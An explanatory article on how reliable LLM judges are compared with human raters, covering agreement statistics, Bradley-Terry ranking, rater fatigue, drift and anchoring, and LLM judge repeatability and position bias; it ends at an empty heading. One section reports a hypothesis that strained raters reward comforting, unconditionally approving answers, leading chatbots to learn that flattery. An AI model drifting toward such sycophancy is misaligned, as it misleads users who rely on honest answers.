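# Reliability of LLM judges compared with human raters

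## How ratings are collected and how their reliability is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model that follows a written prompt to score a piece of work or pick the better of two. A human rater is a crowd worker, trained assessor or subject expert who does the same job. Companies use both to rank chatbots, produce training data for new models and check search results, and schools use them to mark essays. The use of LLM judges spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

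Close agreement among a model's repeated ratings doesn't show that they are correct. Human ratings vary because people tire, lose concentration and hold different opinions. A model given the same request a thousand times may return nearly the same verdict each time, even if that verdict is wrong. Averaging many ratings reduces random variation but doesn't correct an error they all share.

### One question, rated two ways

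One of the test questions in Zheng and colleagues concerns a man who buys five novels at 20 dollars, three history books at 30 and two philosophy books at 45, and asks for the total. One chatbot answered 115 dollars and another 295. (The right total is 280.)

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees a question with two answers and says which is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. An LLM judge receives all of this as one block of text. In their standard prompt, the researchers told the model to act as "an impartial judge" and to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also told it to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The model had to write a short explanation and then finish with A or B for the winner, or C for a tie. On the bookshop question, GPT-4 chose the answer that gave 295. Its explanation listed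 the correct subtotals of 100, 90 and 90 but added them up to 295, although GPT-4 reached the correct total of 280 when it was given the question without the answers.

People do the same task on Arena, a public website that began as a student project at Berkeley called Chatbot Arena. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, visitors type a question, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer, using their own idea of what makes a reply better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Zheng and colleagues also ran a more controlled version, in which 58 raters, mostly graduate students, each judged answers to at least 20 questions from a fixed set of 80 called MT-Bench.

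In pointwise rating, the rater sees one answer alone and scores it on a fixed scale. The LLM judge's prompt hardly changes, except that it asks for a number from 1 to 10 instead of a letter, and a human rater would get the same request. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) describe how Bloomberg Law, a legal research service, uses this method. Human raters and LLM judges there score how relevant a passage is to a lawyer's query from 1 to 4, and use the same scale for the completeness and readability of machine-written answers. The hard part, for either kind of rater, is deciding what a score of 3 means and applying it consistently from day to day.

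### Why projects want millions of ratings

Ranking close competitors takes many votes. It takes around 10,000 to distinguish a 51 percent win rate from an even one by two standard errors, and a leaderboard covers hundreds of models. Arena had just over 3 million votes in April 2025. By June 2026 the total had passed 82 million, according to *$100M in eight months*, a note by Angelopoulos, the company's chief executive.

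Developers also use votes to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer. They then adjust a chatbot or image generator until its output scores well. Arena used 5 million pairwise votes to improve image generators this way, together with rewards based on explicit rubrics.

No More Marking reports in *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* that it has assessed nearly 3 million pieces of school writing since 2017. It recommends that schools now leave 90 percent of the judgements to AI. Bloomberg Law's search team evaluates thousands of query-document pairs every month.

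Low price explains much of the interest in LLM judges. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026) paid about $120 for a ranking built on 20,000 LLM comparisons of research papers. That is 0.6 cents a comparison, far less than it would cost to pay a person to read two papers.

### From comparisons to scores

A heap of verdicts saying that A beat B is not yet a ranking. The usual way to get one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item i a quality score q_i and assumes that

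P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q_i − q_j)))

Equal scores give each side a 50 percent chance of winning. A gap of 0.4 gives the higher-scored side a chance of 1 / (1 + 0.67), or about 60 percent, while a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Adding the same amount to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the model needs a constraint, such as making the scores sum to zero. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Arena builds its leaderboards with this model.

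Epstein and colleagues randomly paired off 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, 40 times and had the model GPT-5-mini choose the better paper in each pair. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of papers, which Zheng and colleagues saw as the main drawback of pairwise rating, and 1,000 papers make 499,500 pairs. The Bradley-Terry model eases this problem because it can place every paper on one scale from a small fraction of the pairs, here about 4 percent.

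Pointwise rating needs only one mark per item, but Zheng and colleagues expected it to miss small differences and its marks to shift whenever a project changed its judge model. Comparisons are less affected by such shifts, because differences in harshness, called severity, can change the marks without changing the order. A rater who takes two marks off everything still puts two answers in the same order as a lenient colleague does. Epstein and colleagues prefer comparisons for the same reason, provided the model's preferences are reasonably consistent.

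No More Marking, a company that sells comparative judgement, uses an online demonstration to argue that people judge better by comparison. Most players get under half right when they judge eight shades of purple on an absolute scale, and all of them right when they compare shades. A commenter on the article fairly objects that nobody has spent years learning to link the number 4 with a shade of purple, whereas an experienced reader has standards for good writing. Comparisons also rank answers without showing whether any of them is good enough. In the bookshop example, an answer with a wrong total won.

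Pairwise votes and individual scores can be converted into each other. In July 2026 Arena launched AutoEval, which automatically generates votes on a new model before enough people have tried it. According to Arena, the underlying reward model learned from pairwise votes but scores each answer separately. The system then converts the difference between two scores into a probability of winning, which for two answers is the Bradley-Terry formula.

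### Random error, drift and bias

A rating's error is its distance from the true quality of the item. Random error varies from one rating to the next without a pattern, as when a rater skims a paragraph or wavers between a 6 and a 7. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes label noise as a mismatch between what a rater reports and what they think, and lists inattention, fatigue and ambiguous instructions among its causes.

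Systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers, pushes ratings in the same direction each time. Rater drift is a change in how one rater judges over a session, a day or a project, so that errors close together in time resemble each other. Fatigue can cause drift in people. Models do not tire, but Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) warn in *Reliability without Validity* that companies update the models they host, sometimes without announcing it, so a judge may rate differently in May than it did in March.

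True quality is harder to define for a joke than for the answer to an arithmetic problem. When no fact determines the correct rating, Resnick and colleagues treat disagreement among raters as information about opinion. For example, a post that 90 percent of raters call dehumanizing differs from one that 60 percent do. A project can then take the average view of some population as its target and define bias as distance from that average. This target may change, because what users consider a good response changes over time, as Arena found when training its reward model.

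Reliability is how far repeated ratings of the same item agree, whether or not they are right. Validity is how far ratings measure the quality they are meant to measure. Under *LLJ Cards* (2026), an LLM judge is valid only if people can meaningfully interpret its scores as scores of the intended concept. A judge can therefore be reliable without being valid. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven LLM judges on small edits, some that preserved the relevant meaning and some that changed it. The researchers set the cut-offs so that every judge was steady under harmless edits, and the judges scored 0.945 for steadiness but 0.319 for responding to edits that changed the meaning. The judges tended to notice edits that broadened a claim, but largely missed edits that made the text assert a claim more firmly.

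### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It takes no account of luck, since two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which luck alone would make them agree, given how often each rater uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs and agree on 80. If each rater picks A half the time, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. If each picks A 90 times, p_e rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to −0.11, because all 80 agreements are on A and none are on B.

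Norman and colleagues recommend kappa as the main measure for LLM judges, and on MT-Bench they report agreement percentages that exceed kappa by 34 to 41 points. Chance agreement, which kappa corrects for, probably explains only part of that gap. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict 84.9 percent of the time and had a kappa of 0.511. If chance agreement were one third, as the paper assumes, 84.9 percent would give a kappa of about 0.77. The percentage excludes pairs that people called a tie, but kappa probably includes them, in which case the two figures describe different sets of items.

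Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle more than two raters and ordered scales, where it treats 3 versus 4 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 4. The choice of measure can change how reliable a judge appears. For OpenAI's GPT-4o on legal material, Pradhan and colleagues report 56 percent agreement with people, a kappa of 0.35 and an alpha of 0.70. Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious, so a judge that is often one step away from the human mark can have a low kappa but a respectable alpha. Alpha works less well when most items get the same mark, and Pradhan and colleagues prefer a related measure, Gwet's AC2, for such data.

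Test-retest reliability is a rater's agreement with its own earlier verdicts on the same items. No More Marking observes that markers who return to a piece of writing after a few weeks often change their minds. To test a model, the experimenter runs the same prompt again. Norman and colleagues did so three to five times per item, with caching off so the system couldn't return a stored reply. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.992, the highest in the study. It also had the worst position bias, which is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. One slot's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from 50%.

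High agreement with people can also mislead, because a less accurate classifier can match human labels as often as a perfect one. Resnick and colleagues imagine human labels that are right 90 percent of the time. A perfect classifier would agree with those labels on 90 percent of items, and so would a classifier that is right only 80 percent of the time, if it repeated every human mistake and added as many of its own.

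### Bias and averaging

The numbers in this example are invented. Raters mark an essay out of 100. People are right on average, but their marks have a spread (a standard deviation) of 10 points. An LLM judge has a spread of 1 point and a bias of 3, so it marks the essay 3 points too high. When a project averages k independent ratings,

mean squared error = bias² + variance / k

and the square root of this is the typical error in points.

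| Ratings averaged | Error, people | Error, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

A single run of the model is as accurate as the combined judgement of ten people. Resnick and colleagues call this kind of figure rater equivalence, the smallest number of human raters whose combined judgement matches the machine's. But the model's error never falls below 3, however many times it is run, and twelve people together have a lower error than that. A project that can pay for only two ratings per essay should therefore use the model, while one that can pay for 25 should use people.

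In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of a group, such as women, would find an online comment toxic. They treated the average verdict of at least 50 members of that group as the correct answer. One LLM estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own verdicts. Running the same model more times improved accuracy only modestly.

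The word "independent" carries a good deal of weight in the formula. If raters tend to make the same errors on the same items, with a correlation of γ between any two of them, Amin and colleagues show that the error becomes

mean squared error = bias² + γ × variance + (1 − γ) × variance / k

and the middle term stays however large k grows. In the invented example a correlation of only 0.09 between the human raters would be enough to stop any crowd, of any size, from getting below 3 points. The people's advantage therefore depends on their making different mistakes.

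Adding different LLM judges helps for the same reason, up to a point. *CyclicJudge* (2026) separates the variance of a benchmark score into random noise, which shrinks with more data, and a judge-bias term, which shrinks only as the project uses more of the judges in a pool. That term measures each judge against the pool's average, so it leaves out any bias the whole pool shares.

In the conference ranking by Epstein and colleagues, extra verdicts from one model soon did little to improve agreement with the conference's decisions. After 5 rounds of comparisons, a random accepted paper ranked above a random rejected one 65.2 percent of the time. This rose to 70.1 percent after 20 rounds and 70.8 percent after 40. More rounds would hardly raise it further, although some of the remaining disagreement arises because the conference's own decisions involve a fair amount of chance.

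A bias matters less when it is the same for every item. If a judge adds three points to every essay, the ranking doesn't change, and a modest set of reliable human marks would be enough to measure the error and subtract it. If the judge adds three points only to long essays, those essays move up the ranking, and running the judge again doesn't correct this.

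## How human ratings change with fatigue, time and order

Averaging many people's ratings works well only if the people make different mistakes. In April 2021, staff at Microsoft's search engine Bing saw many raters' labels shift together. A daily score for one part of the search page, built from tens of thousands of human labels, usually moves by about 0.1 points a day on a 100-point scale, but it fell by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight. Nobody had changed the rating system or the workload, and the score returned to normal when staff collected fresh labels. The biggest changes came mostly from countries where many people were observing a religious festival that had just begun. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, suspect that some raters were tired or hungry, but they didn't interview the raters and can't prove it.

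### The hour, the weekday and the session

To study the effects of time, Thomas and colleagues analyzed several hundred thousand labels from Bing's routine work, in which raters judged how well a web page answered a query. The researchers converted the five levels of the rating scale, from "bad" to "perfect", to numbers from 0 to 100, spaced 25 points apart. The raters had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, and Microsoft audited their work. They were paid by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. The researchers expect larger effects among people with less training and more reason to hurry.

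Raters were harshest between 2 and 6 in the morning, local time, and most generous in the morning and early afternoon. The average label ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean at the harshest hour to 2.71 points above it at the most generous. The effect remained when the researchers fitted a model with a separate baseline for each rater, to account for different people working at different hours. They suggest mood as one possible cause.

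The day of the week mattered less, with averages ranging from 1.02 points below the mean to 1.22 above it. Raters were generally more generous early in the week, but the pattern varied by country. Americans gave much higher labels at weekends, and Spaniards gave very low ones on Mondays.

Thomas and colleagues define a session as a string of labels from one person with no break longer than an hour. Within a session, labels rose by 1.09 points per hour, or by 0.013 points per label. The difference between consecutive labels also shrank slightly as the session went on, and each label took about 0.16 seconds less than the one before.

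The researchers think fatigue is a more likely reason for the faster work than skill, because the labels also became higher and more alike. Raters have to check each page for several qualities, such as expertise and whether it suits the user's region, and a tired rater may find it easier to assume that a page is good enough. The researchers also concede that the screen's design may have made the buttons for good scores easier to click.

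Fatigue alone doesn't explain the pattern. Labels rose most steeply during sessions around 8am and 5pm, but fell during those in the middle of the night. If tiredness always made people lenient, long night sessions should have produced some of the highest labels.

### Two search engines, two times of day

Shifts of a few points are small compared with a 25-point step, but they can be as large as the difference between Bing's current ranking system and a slightly improved one, which is usually a few points at most.

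Suppose the old system's pages should score 60 on average and the new system's pages should score 58. Raters score the old system at 3am, when their labels run 3.5 points low, and the new one at 1pm, when they run 2 points high. (These figures are invented, but both shifts are within the range Thomas and colleagues measured.) The old system gets 56.5 and the new one gets 60, so the worse system wins by 3.5 points. Collecting more labels at the same hours wouldn't correct this result, but would make it look more certain.

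A company could accidentally compare two systems using labels collected at different times. The old system's pages usually have labels already, but a new system often finds pages that nobody has rated, and raters label those later. The delay may be hours or days, or even years for long-running research benchmarks. Thomas and colleagues advise releasing the labelling jobs for all systems at the same time. They also suggest having raters label some pages again at different times to detect any shift in the labels.

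### The influence of earlier items

Anchoring is the influence of an earlier rating on later ones. To look for it, Thomas and colleagues grouped more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 raters by the first label of each session. When a session began with "perfect", later labels were 47 percent more likely than usual to be "perfect". When it began with "bad", they were 9 percent more likely to be "bad" and 14 percent less likely to be "perfect". Only "fair", which raters seldom used, didn't follow this pattern.

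The effect faded over the session, which is better evidence of anchoring than the percentages are. The second label was the most likely to match the first, the third was less likely, and the match rate levelled off some time after the tenth. A lenient rater, or a session in a language that Bing handles well, could produce the same percentages without any anchoring, but either would raise labels throughout the session and so wouldn't explain the fading.

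Researchers disagree about which way the documents a rater has already seen shift later ratings. In a 2013 experiment that Thomas and colleagues cite, Scholer and colleagues controlled the quality of the first 20 documents each rater saw and examined the labels for the next 28. Raters who started with good documents became harsher, and those who started with poor ones became more generous, with a difference of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. Scholer's raters worked through one long topic, while Bing's saw a mixture of queries, which may explain why the two effects were opposite.

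Raters also gave higher scores as they became familiar with a website. Each additional page they saw from the same site was rated about 0.5 points higher, so the fifth page scored on average 2 points higher than the first. The pages came in more or less random order, so there was no reason for the later ones to be better. A search engine that often returns pages from a few large sites would benefit from this effect.

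### Harsh and lenient raters

All of these effects are small compared with the differences between raters. After adjusting for session length, Thomas and colleagues estimated a baseline score for each rater, and these ranged from 7 to 79 points.

| Source of variation at Bing | Size on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Hour of the day | −3.79 to +2.71 |
| Day of the week | −1.02 to +1.22 |
| Each hour within a session | +1.09 |
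| Each further page from the same website | +0.5 |
| Gap between raters at the first and third quartiles | 13 |
| Gap between the harshest and most lenient rater | 72 |

Some of the spread may reflect real differences in quality, since people rate only pages in languages they can read, and Bing may work better in some languages than in others. Even so, a 13-point gap is half a step on the rating scale and twice the difference between the best and worst hours of the day.

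Differences in severity between raters largely average out if a project has many raters and assigns the work at random. If severity follows a bell curve, a gap of 13 points between the quartiles means a standard deviation of about 10. With 200 different raters for each of two systems, severity would typically push the two averages apart by about 1 point. In the example of the two search engines, the time of day pushed the averages apart by 5.5 points, because it affected everyone working at that hour.

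In a small project where three people each mark a different system, differences in the scores may reflect the raters more than the systems. Thomas and colleagues recommend measuring each rater's severity and considering a correction for it, for example by subtracting the rater's average from each of their marks. This subtraction works only if the raters have seen items of similar quality.

### Fatigue and accuracy

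People's labels change over a session in the Bing data, but the data don't show whether the later labels are less accurate. To measure that, researchers need items whose correct scores they already know.

Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, ran an experiment in which 72 raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers from the speaking section of TOEFL, a test of English. The raters worked under four conditions, which differed in how long they scored in a day and how long they went without a break. The researchers had already assigned a "true" score to 5,446 of the answers.

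Accuracy was high overall, but on average raters who worked shorter shifts or shorter sessions were more accurate, more consistent and more productive. Accuracy and consistency were highest among raters who worked a six-hour day in three two-hour sessions. This is stronger evidence of fatigue than Bing's because the experimenters set the hours and could compare the scores with a standard. However, if they divided the raters equally, each condition had only 18 people.

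Most people stay accurate through a short session of easy work. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined the records of 2,571 crowd workers who each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Their average accuracy was 94.9 percent. Only 18 workers, or 0.7 percent, lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first half of the session and the second. Harder pictures didn't cause these drops, because other workers labelled the same pictures correctly.

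Some of the 18 raters declined suddenly. One was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse. Another fell to about 15 percent accuracy for a short stretch and then recovered completely. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, which are easy questions meant to catch people who aren't trying. A project that checks only a rater's average accuracy could easily miss lapses like these.

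Harder work may bring larger declines, even among experts. Mou and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alshabibi and colleagues of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears, fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning.

Thomas and colleagues found that Bing's raters gave the required answer on test items about 0.3 percent less often for each extra kind of work they took on that day. Switching between jobs may not be the cause, because raters who are doing badly at one job may move to another to avoid a ban.

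### Falling agreement over a long project

Some labeling projects last for weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language that all three speak natively. The students labeled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets each.

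Randolph's kappa, a measure of agreement, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it assumes that a rater who guesses would use every label equally often. With five labels, the fall means that pairs of students agreed on about 94 percent of tweets at the start and 68 percent at the end. Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on a common scale even though agreement was poor in the last three batches.

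Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that the students began labeling without much thought. Their evidence is that the average run of identical consecutive labels by the same student grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, most clearly for two of the three students.

But runs also occur by chance. Shuffling all the final labels would give an average run of about 1.6 labels, because most of the tweets are either negative or neutral. The late runs are only a little longer, and a few more neutral tweets in the later batches could account for the difference. The runs are therefore weak evidence that the students had stopped paying attention.

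The students' speed was a poor indicator of how well they agreed. They took about 20 seconds per tweet in training and under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the biggest gain in speed came while agreement was still high. They spent no more and no less time on tweets they disagreed about than on the others.

Abdulmumin and colleagues' main claim is that people agree more when they label the same item at about the same time. For tweets that all three students labelled within one minute, kappa was 0.98. It was 0.80 when the gap between the first and last label was between a minute and a day, and 0.65 when the gap was longer. The researchers conclude that labelling at the same time puts people in a similar frame of mind. They recommend short deadlines for each batch and, where possible, live sessions where everyone labels the same items together.

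A simpler explanation for the figure of 0.98 is that the students discussed the tweets while labeling them. At 10 or 20 seconds per tweet, three people labeling 901 tweets within a minute of one another would have to stay within a few tweets of each other for hours. People who work separately soon get ahead of or behind each other, so the students may well have sat together. The software hid their labels from each other, but they could still have talked about the tweets. If they did, their labels weren't independent, and high agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy.

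The time gaps also grew as the project went on, from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh. Anything else that changed over those weeks, such as boredom or the end-of-term deadlines that the researchers mention, would produce the same link between long gaps and low agreement. Comparing short and long gaps within a single batch would help separate these causes. A better test would assign the gaps at random and keep the raters apart.

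### When raters contradict themselves

Raters also disagree with their own earlier labels. Thomas and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Scholer and colleagues examined labels from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. When a rater judged two nearly identical documents for the same topic, there was a 15 to 24 percent chance that the labels would differ. In some collections, this chance rose with the time between the two labels. These reversals were enough to change the ranking of the search systems.

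More recent projects deliberately show raters some items twice. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied a phrase that many readers associate with machine-written text. Two experienced researchers labeled 1,000 uses of it in scientific papers as annoying, legitimate or unsure. In each of two batches, 40 items reappeared later under new identifiers. One rater gave the same label 76 percent of the time and the other 84 percent. With about 80 repeats each, the difference between the raters could be due to chance.

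These two people agreed with each other on 74 percent of items, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.18 because both considered most uses legitimate and would often have agreed by chance. When judging which uses were annoying, each rater agreed with their own earlier ratings far more than with the other rater's. Much of their disagreement therefore came from differences in taste, which asking either person again would not remove.

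People are less consistent on harder tasks. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to find 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again. Self-agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.44, with 0.51 for psychologists and communication experts and 0.39 for teachers, parents and teenagers. On average, people repeated only 65 percent of their first-round technique labels in the second round.

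A detailed marking guide seems to help graders stay consistent over time. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks*, Beckman, Burke and colleagues (2024) had an instructor and four undergraduates score the same answers twice, ten weeks apart. They measured the agreement between each grader's two sets of scores with a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.82 for the instructor, who had written the guide, and between 0.57 and 0.74 for the undergraduates.

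A rater's inconsistency limits how closely anyone else can agree with them. Suppose a person choosing between two labels reverses 20 percent of their verdicts on a second look. If each verdict is equally likely to be a slip, about 11 percent of the person's labels depart from their settled view, so even a judge that always matched that view would agree with only about 89 percent of the labels. Some of an LLM judge's disagreements with one person may therefore be the person's slips rather than the judge's mistakes.

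### How practice helps

People learn as they work, so a changed verdict can also be a better one. The raters in Markiewicz and colleagues' study averaged 6.6 minutes per text in the first round and 5.9 in the repeat round, and they became more certain of their answers. Agreement rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the experts and barely changed among the others. The change for the whole group was too small to distinguish from chance.

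The researchers also tested the labels by using them to teach language models the task. A model given 30 examples from the second round scored 0.536 for overlap with the majority's labels, compared with 0.521 for a model given 30 from the first. People's confidence clearly grew, but the evidence that their labels improved is weak. The task has no agreed correct answers, and the later labels may have matched the test labels better partly because both came from people who had some practice.

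The four undergraduates in Beckman and colleagues' study made clearer progress. On the first day they had only a model answer and some spoken advice, and their agreement with the instructor ranged from 0.46 to 0.72. Three of them improved by about 0.1 within the week. The fourth, who had the most experience, started highest and stayed about the same. Ten weeks later the group's overall agreement had hardly changed.

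The improvement may have come from better instructions, since the students received a detailed marking guide on the fifth day. They improved little more over the following weeks, when they graded other questions. This suggests that a clear guide and a few days of training provide most of the benefit, at least for short statistics answers marked 0, 1 or 2.

Experienced people may have little left to learn about scoring. In *The influence of training and experience on rater performance*, Davis (2016) had 20 English teachers score TOEFL speaking answers in one session before training and three after it. Davis (2014) had earlier reported, with some surprise, that the raters' severity and consistency were already typical of working language tests in the first session, before they had seen the scoring guide. The example answers they heard in that session may have helped.

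Practice and fatigue can both affect ratings in the same project. Raters improve while they learn what each mark means, and may become careless once the task is familiar. The Setswana students had two rounds of training with discussion, yet their agreement was far lower at the end than at the start.

Judging the same thing repeatedly can also make people more sensitive to it. In a study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, one rater called 11.5 percent of a phrase's uses in recent papers annoying in the main set and 17.9 percent in a later set. This rater reported noticing the phrase more as the work went on. The other rater's figure fell from 8.3 to 5 percent. A rater's standard can therefore drift in either direction, and the change doesn't show whether they are getting better at the task.

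### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that the mood and stress of people who choose between chatbot answers may influence what chatbots learn. They propose that raters who work for long periods under strain or read distressing material come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. This is a hypothesis, and the paper contains no data from raters.

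Such a shift would survive averaging, like any other bias. Let p₀ be the chance that a rater in a normal state picks the comforting answer, f the share of choices that people make under strain, and δ the amount by which strain raises that chance. Then

overall chance of picking the comforting answer = p₀ + f × δ

In one of the paper's examples, a fifth of the choices come from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. If the choices would otherwise split evenly, the comforting answer is now chosen 53% of the time. A reward model trained on those choices would score comforting answers slightly higher, and a chatbot trained to score well would produce more of them.

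Shared working conditions would also make the problem harder to detect by correlating the raters' errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group. These raters would provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. These examples use illustrative values, and nobody has measured the correlation among people who compare chatbot answers.

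The hypothesis that distressing work makes raters prefer comforting answers rests mostly on evidence from content moderators, who remove violent and abusive material and often work under heavy strain. It is not known whether people who compare chatbot answers work under similar conditions, or whether strain changes their choices. The most direct test would check whether raters pick comforting answers more often the longer they have been exposed to distressing material. Companies have the data for this test but haven't released it. If raters' choices stayed stable over time for similar questions and models, the hypothesis would be much less plausible.

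Bing's festival episode shows that many raters can shift together, but it offers only limited support for this hypothesis. Those raters apparently became harsher towards pages in general, whereas the hypothesis requires a change in which kind of answer people prefer. Comparing answers removes the effect of a general change in harshness but not of a change in preference.

### What pairwise comparison removes

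A simple model of a mark shows why. Suppose that

mark = quality + severity + time shift + random error

where severity belongs to the rater, and the time shift covers the hour, the weekday and the point in the session. If one person looks at answers A and B together, severity and the time shift are the same for both. Subtracting one mark from the other leaves

mark of A − mark of B = quality of A − quality of B + random error

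In the example of the two search engines, raters who saw both engines' results side by side would have favoured the old one at any hour, apart from random error. Comparison also helps when a lenient rater can give both pages the top score, "perfect", despite a real difference between them.

Raters sometimes compare answers even when the task doesn't ask them to. Some of the undergraduates in Beckman and colleagues' study said that, without a detailed guide, they kept looking back at answers they had already scored to judge whether a new one was better or worse. This can make a person's scores more consistent within a session, but it also lets the first few answers influence the rest.

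Random order gives pointwise ratings some of the same protection. If each rater sees items from all the systems in shuffled order, the rater's severity and drift affect every system about equally and largely cancel in a comparison of averages. Zamaraeva and colleagues relied on this when they compared older papers with newer ones. Their raters' changing standards made the overall rate of annoying uses uncertain but had less effect on the difference between the two groups. Individual marks still contain the shift, so shuffling doesn't help an essay that a harsh marker reads late at night.

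Inattention still distorts results when raters compare answers in pairs. Suppose careful raters would choose answer A over answer B 70 percent of the time, but people guess at random on one pair in five. A's share becomes 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 percent. A still wins, but the gap between the two answers' scores in the Bradley-Terry model shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66, so detecting it takes more votes.

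Inattention does more harm when it favors one system. Suppose that careful raters would choose a new system 45 percent of the time, that its answer always appears on the left, and that people click left without reading on one pair in five. The new system's share is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 100 = 56 percent, so the worse system wins. Showing each system equally often on each side would reduce that share to 46 percent. Bing's raters did show some preference for the answer on the left.

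Comparing two items also preserves any error that favours one of them. If a rater knows only one of two websites, familiarity helps only that one. If strain makes people prefer comforting answers, it changes which answer they choose. Raters who share such a preference will produce the same wrong ranking whether they compare the answers or score them one at a time.

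## Whether an LLM judge gives the same verdict twice

People often contradict their own earlier ratings. An LLM judge can too, but its consistency is easier to test because the model has no memory of its last verdict and an experimenter can repeat the same request as often as the budget allows. The verdict may change because the software picks words partly at random, someone has reworded the prompt, the company has replaced the model, or the prompt also contains other items.

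### Random choice and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score z_i for every possible next token i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The user can usually choose the temperature, T. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a judge has a 60 percent chance of writing A and a 40 percent chance of writing B. At 0.5 the chance of A rises to 69 percent. At 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the verdict is A every time, and repeated runs no longer show how close the scores for A and B were.

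Even at temperature 0, an LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same input. Companies process many customers' requests together, and the grouping can slightly change how the computer rounds its sums. This can change which token the model picks only when the top two have almost the same score. But if the judge writes an explanation before its verdict, one different word near the start can change the rest of the explanation and the verdict.

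### Twenty-one judges at temperature 0

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements on three benchmarks from 21 models made by nine companies. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 pairs of answers that people had already compared, and JudgeBench supplied 350 harder pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The third, RewardBench, has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, but they didn't use it to test repeatability. They set the temperature to 0 and switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could. Judges that reason at length before answering might behave differently.

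Sixteen of the judges evaluated the same MT-Bench and JudgeBench items three to five times. Their test-retest reliability, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 means perfect repetition), averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, which has harder items. Some judges were less consistent on the harder items, but not all. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, fell from 0.934 to 0.840, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.977 on one benchmark and 0.978 on the other.

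The researchers also swapped the order of the two answers. The median judge then changed its verdict on 9 percent of MT-Bench items and 17 percent of JudgeBench items. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13 percent on MT-Bench to 38 percent on JudgeBench, while the rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 4 percent to 2. A plausible reason is that strong judges can usually tell which JudgeBench answer is correct, while weaker ones can't and choose based on position.

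Repeatability is a poor guide to a judge's quality. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest score (0.992) but also the worst position bias. On JudgeBench, it changed its verdict on 37 percent of pairs when the answers switched places, even though it scored 0.979 for repeatability. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less repeatable on both benchmarks but far less affected by order, so a team that only reran the same prompts would have chosen Qwen. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable without comparing the answers.

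### Why other studies find less stable judges

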